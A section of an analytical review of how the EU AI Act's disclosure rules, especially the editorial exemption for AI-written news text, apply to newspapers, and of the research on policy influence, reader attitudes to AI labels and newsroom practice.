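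Finally, a reader asks the newspaper's chatbot who won in her district. If the newspaper put the chatbot into service under its own name, it is the provider and must make sure she knows she is dealing with AI. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" or stating generally that services on the website use AI is too vague. The newspaper can hardly argue that she is obviously dealing with AI, because the Commission does not accept that argument for chatbots open to the general public, which includes children and other vulnerable people. The answer needs no visible label under the text rule, because only she can see it and the newspaper therefore has not published it.

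### Is the editorial exemption justified?

A newspaper is legally responsible for what it publishes, whether a reporter, a news agency or a program wrote the first draft. If an editor has checked the facts, readers have much of the protection they would expect from a human-written article. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to keep editors involved, since they can avoid the label only by reviewing the text properly. It limits how far public authorities intrude on editing, which matters for press freedom.

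The exemption for articles reviewed by an editor is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the label. According to the European Commission's code, labels should tell people that content is artificial, not whether they can trust it. An editor can make an AI-written article more reliable, but AI still wrote it. A reader who wants to know this for its own sake, perhaps because she pays for journalists' work, may never find out. *AI-generated journalism* (Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues, 2024), which Helberger co-wrote, compares the Act's rules with what news readers want to know.

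The hidden marks are only a partial remedy, because readers may not be able to run an article through a detection tool. Watermarks in plain text can be unreliable, so the code allows providers to restrict detection tools for such text to verified experts.

It is also difficult to check whether an editor has really reviewed a text. An unlabelled article looks the same whether she spent an hour on it or a few seconds. The Commission rules out cursory approval, but an authority that receives a complaint may have little evidence without a record of individual reviews. It could ask the editors how they handled the story, but the exemption helps to avoid that kind of intrusion. Journalism Research's project *Who has to say it was AI?* examines how European news organisations apply the exemption in practice.

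The exemption seems a reasonable limit on what the state can demand, but a poor guide to what a newspaper should tell its readers. Although the exemption does not require it, a publisher could state on its website which kinds of articles it drafts with AI and who checks them. This would answer much of the objection without a label on every article or an official in the newsroom.

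## The research the authors called for and what it has found

In *The European AI Act and How It Matters for Research into AI*, Helberger and Diakopoulos asked media scholars to inform AI policy while it was taking shape and to study its consequences once lawmakers had adopted it. There is much more to report on the first task, because the disclosure rules are only a few months old and the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

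Porlezza cites the commentary and builds on it. The other studies described here address the same questions but do not necessarily build on the commentary, although Helberger co-wrote two of them.

### Media in European AI policy

Porlezza studied how far the EU and the Council of Europe were regulating AI in journalism. He gathered the public policy documents on AI that the two institutions had issued since April 2018. His tables list 20 from the EU and five from the Council of Europe, though he gives the total as 24. He searched them for "media", "journalism" and related terms such as "broadcasting" and "newspapers", then read the passages he found and grouped them by topic.

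The word "media" appeared 20 times in the collection. "Journalism" appeared four times, always in the Digital Services Act. The passages on media dealt with the diversity and independence of the press, the media's place in the policy debate, teaching people about AI, or risks such as disinformation. None of the documents separately addressed how journalists gather, produce and distribute news.

The word count and Porlezza's closer reading both suggest that the drafters were mostly thinking of platforms when they wrote about risks to public debate. The count is a crude measure, since the final Act's rule on AI-generated text affects newspapers a good deal without mentioning them. Porlezza suspects that the focus on platforms has to do with who took part in the consultations. News organisations were missing from the one on the Commission's 2020 white paper, and although more of them commented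 on the AI Act, they remained less involved than companies such as Google and Microsoft.

Pierson, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Governing artificial intelligence in the media and communications sector*, give a similar account of an earlier stage. The expert group whose ethics guidelines shaped the 2021 draft had 52 members, including someone from Google but no media scholars and nobody from a public broadcaster or a European online-only news company. Pierson and colleagues submitted their article in December 2021, before Helberger and Diakopoulos had finished the commentary, so the two teams seem to have reached similar concerns independently.

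The article grew out of a committee of six academics and six industry representatives, which met in 2020 and collected 44 examples of good and bad uses of AI in media and communications. The academics then identified five blind spots in European policy:

- an infrastructure built to collect data and hold people's attention
- the growing power of a few large companies, many of them based outside Europe
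- the cultural and democratic role of the media
- the opaque ways in which AI sorts people into categories and adapts content to them
- the preference of technology companies for regulating themselves

They also objected that the risk-based approach misses harm that builds up slowly and affects society as a whole. A single crime story at the top of a home page does no measurable damage, for example, but years of them might change how safe residents think their town is. A law based on whether a particular use could seriously harm someone will tend to miss this kind of effect.

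The criticism applies more to platforms than to newspapers, however. Pierson and colleagues define their sector broadly enough to include telecoms operators and parts of the computing industry, and the evidence they cite on polarisation and radicalisation comes largely from social media. Their recommendations are also rather general and would have been hard to turn into an article of the Act. They want policymakers to correct imbalances in the control of data, developers to design systems that give people more power, and everyone involved to share responsibility. Porlezza was more specific. He liked the Council of Europe's plan to combine general principles with detailed guidance for journalism, and the Council issued that guidance in 2023.

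Helberger (2024) used a fictional scenario instead in *FutureNewsCorp, or how the AI Act changed the future of news*. Fiction can draw attention to a consequence that lawmakers have not considered, but it is not evidence that the consequence will occur.

It is hard to say whether any of this work changed the law. After the commentary appeared, lawmakers added democracy to the Act's aims and wrote a rule on AI-written text with an exemption for editors, both of which fit media scholars' concerns. But broadcasters were lobbying at the same time, and ChatGPT had made such text a political issue. Researchers would have to trace the amendments through the negotiations to separate these influences.

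### What readers say they want

Towards the end of the negotiations, El Ali, Venkatraj and colleagues tried to find out what was unclear about the planned disclosure rules (*Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations*, 2024). Sixteen researchers, designers and engineers read parts of Article 52 of the draft at two workshops, in December 2023 and January 2024, and wrote down questions beginning with who, what, when, where, why or how. After removing duplicates and irrelevant entries, the team had 149 questions, 41 of them about ethics, law and policy.

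One participant asked who decides whether it is obvious from the context that a person is dealing with AI. The Commission's guidelines have since answered this for chatbots open to the general public. Another asked why disclosure should be a right at all, which is harder to answer. Nine of the 16 participants came from computer science and engineering, and most were under 35, so their list is a useful guide to what specialists find unclear but is little help in understanding newspaper readers.

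Piasecki and colleagues surveyed 1,448 members of the Dutch public and used 227 of them in an experiment. Each participant saw one headline, about either a private donation to the national museum or rising immigration, with a label attributing the article to a human journalist or to AI. Participants then rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

The clearest result was that 60.3% of participants agreed they would feel manipulated if they were not told that AI had written the news they read, while 21.5% disagreed. Their answers did not differ significantly between the two headlines or the two labels. Piasecki and colleagues conclude that the editorial exemption goes against readers' interests, because people want to know about AI authorship even if an editor has reviewed the text.

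The survey does not quite support that conclusion, because the statement described news written by AI "instead of a human journalist" and did not mention an editor. Some of the 60.3% might not mind an AI-written article that an editor had checked carefully, though others might still object. The survey could have tested this directly by asking half the participants about reviewed articles and the other half about unreviewed ones.

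The evidence that readers want more control is weaker still. Piasecki and colleagues asked about seven forms of control or engagement, and the average participant was roughly neutral on all of them, leaning slightly towards disagreement. The researchers report fairly high agreement with two, being able to filter out news from the source they had seen and being able to report the article. They describe the average ratings for these, about 3.9, as above the scale's midpoint of 3, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. A sizeable minority did want some of the other forms: 38.1% wanted to be able to complain to the news organisation, 29.9% wanted more information about how it produced and distributed the news, and 24.3% wanted to be able to talk to the editor.

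On the basis of the survey and their reading of the law, Piasecki and colleagues make several recommendations for Article 50:

- Newspapers should label an article if AI wrote part of its substance or if a journalist only paraphrased AI text, but not if the journalist used AI just for research.
- The editorial exemption should apply only if the editor has transformed the text so much that it no longer counts as AI-generated.
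- Readers should be able to find out where AI was used and who was responsible, and to filter, flag or complain about articles.
- Explanations should be clear enough for children and vulnerable adults, since a publisher cannot know who is visiting its website.

The Commission interpreted the exemption less strictly in its July 2026 guidelines, which accept a proper review even if the editor changes nothing.

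Their best argument, which does not depend on the survey, concerns the purpose of the text label. If it is meant to help readers judge whether an article is reliable, it gives them too little information, because both people and AI make mistakes. If it is meant to help readers exercise their rights, they have hardly any to exercise, apart from complaining about a breach of the Act. That leaves a moral right to know who or what wrote the text, and it is hard to see why an editor's approval should remove it. Press freedom may justify limiting that right, but it does not explain the label's purpose.

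### What labels do to readers

Even when people want a label, it may not affect what they do. In the Dutch experiment, the label made no significant difference to whether participants said they would share the article, pay for it or report it as misleading. The only significant difference in what they said they would do was between topics. Participants told that a journalist had written the article were more inclined to discuss it if it was about immigration than if it was about the museum. Two thirds of all participants said they would do nothing.

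This might reassure publishers who fear that disclosing their use of AI will drive readers away, but the experiment was too small to rule that out. The published statistics imply about 207 usable answers, or roughly 50 for each combination of headline and label. Groups of that size can reveal a large effect but easily miss a small one, and even a 2% loss of subscribers would matter to a newspaper.

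In an additional analysis, Piasecki and colleagues found that participants trusted the immigration headline less when the label named AI than when it named a journalist, but they found no such difference for the museum headline. They also cite an earlier study by Altay and Gilardi, in which people were less willing to share headlines labelled as AI-generated. Perhaps readers care more about who wrote an article when its subject is contentious. If so, labels would matter most for political news, which the text rule clearly covers.

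All of these answers describe what people think they would do. Piasecki and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest building a realistic news website and recording how visitors behave. Such a study could show whether people notice the label, and whether they stop reading or come back the next day. It would need to run for some time, because readers may get used to labels, as many have with cookie notices.

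Research on AI labels would also need to look at articles without them. El Ali and colleagues mention the "implied truth effect", in which people who see warnings on some items start to believe that the others are accurate. The editorial exemption could lead to a similar mistake. Readers who see a few AI labels in a newspaper may assume that people wrote everything else, even though an editor has approved some AI-written articles for publication without a label.

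### How newsrooms apply the text rule

The most direct attempt to study the Act's consequences for journalism is *Who has to say it was AI?*, a project of the Media and Journalism Research Center, a non-profit that studies media ownership and independence. The researchers want to know how news organisations interpret the text rule in Article 50(4) and what they tell the public, and how both vary by ownership and country and change during the rule's first year.

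The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026) describes three sources of evidence. For each country, the researchers record which authority, if any, the government has designated to supervise the rule, how a reader could complain, and what guidance the press council offers. They then check each outlet's website for an AI policy, a description of its editorial review, and any labels in a sample of its articles. Finally, they survey and interview newsroom staff about what happens before publication, including whether the person who reviews an AI-written text can reject it.

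Comparing the websites with the interviews should be the most interesting part. A newspaper might promise human review on its website while its staff describe a quick glance before publication. Another might have a careful procedure it has never explained to readers. A website audit alone would make the first newspaper look better than the second.

The work starts with a small group of outlets in Hungary, Romania and Germany, and two researchers examine each outlet independently. If the method works, the center proposes to extend it to Slovakia, Bulgaria, Greece, Italy, Poland, Spain and the Netherlands. The sample in each country would include public broadcasters, private national media, state-aligned outlets, online-only and local media, a news agency and an aggregator. This mix matters because the exemption relies on editorial responsibility, which may mean something quite different at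 a state-aligned outlet than at an independent one. The sample is not meant to represent all European media.

The researchers do not use AI detection software, which they consider unreliable, and they do not judge whether an outlet complies with the law. An article without a label may have been written by a journalist, fall outside the rule or qualify for the exemption, and an outsider cannot tell which. They also point out that the Act does not require newspapers to publish an AI policy, so not having one is not a violation.

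These precautions are sensible, but some problems remain. The interviews are voluntary, and newsrooms with good procedures are probably more willing to discuss them. The project also started too late to observe newsrooms before the rule applied. The center can ask editors whether the rule changed anything, but their recollections are weaker evidence than observations made beforehand. Archived policies, such as those compared in *Local Differences, Global Lessons* in 2025, could provide part of the missing baseline.

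The center planned a first report for November 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The larger comparison, with an open dataset, is due in 2027.

The work that the researchers want to observe is changing. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, published in August 2026, 20 media managers describe how they are reorganising their work as human oversight comes under pressure. The Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, from October, covers five outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI agents to report, edit and publish. A check by a second AI system does not count as human review, so an outlet in Croatia or Italy whose agents do the editing would need to label its articles on public matters unless a person also examined their substance. Reports on a few selected newsrooms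 cannot show how common this is, but they show why a study of editorial review should ask exactly who or what does the reviewing.

### Dependence on AI companies

Helberger and Diakopoulos were already concerned about the power of technology companies in 2022. In a passage Porlezza quotes, they describe platforms as a precondition for taking part in digital society. Newsrooms' reliance on the companies that supply their AI models raises a similar concern, and van Drunen examines this reliance as a threat to media freedom. In her Swiss opinion, Helberger discusses it as infrastructure capture, in which a news organisation can hardly operate without the services of a company it may need to investigate.

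If a newspaper builds its archive search, transcription and translation on one company's model, it would have to test another model, adapt its software and retrain its staff to switch. In the meantime, the supplier could raise its prices, and an editor might hesitate to publish a damaging story about the company. The AI Act does little about this dependence because it deals mainly with the risks and documentation of AI systems and hardly at all with market power, one of the blind spots that Pierson and colleagues had identified.

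The account of how dependence on technology suppliers could threaten a newspaper's independence is so far mainly legal and theoretical, and it doesn't measure how often this happens. Researchers could compare contracts, ask what it would cost newsrooms to change supplier, or check whether newspapers cover their own suppliers differently from other technology companies.

Researchers may have trouble getting the information. Helberger discusses the lack of a research exemption in the AI Act. The terms of use that hinder journalists investigating a model can also hinder academics. Under the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, but the AI Act gives them no comparable right to data from a company that supplies AI to newsrooms.

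### Questions that remain open

The newsroom project leaves out deepfakes, so it will not show how picture desks and audio teams apply the deepfake provisions of Article 50(4). A researcher could test the broadcasters' warning about over-labelling by giving the same edited images to several picture desks and comparing their labelling decisions.

No one seems to have measured how the text rule affects the time editors spend on AI-written articles. The exemption could encourage proper review, but it could also lead publishers to keep their existing routine and call it review. Interviews may reveal some of this, but records of how long editors spent on each text and what they changed would be better evidence, if newsrooms kept them.

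It is not yet known whether the absence of high-risk duties for news recommenders makes any difference. Once those duties apply to recruitment software in December 2027, researchers could compare what a publisher learns from the supplier of its recruitment tool with what it learns from the supplier of its recommender. If the documentation for the recruitment tool is much better, that would be some evidence for Helberger's argument that fewer requirements leave newsrooms with fewer guarantees.
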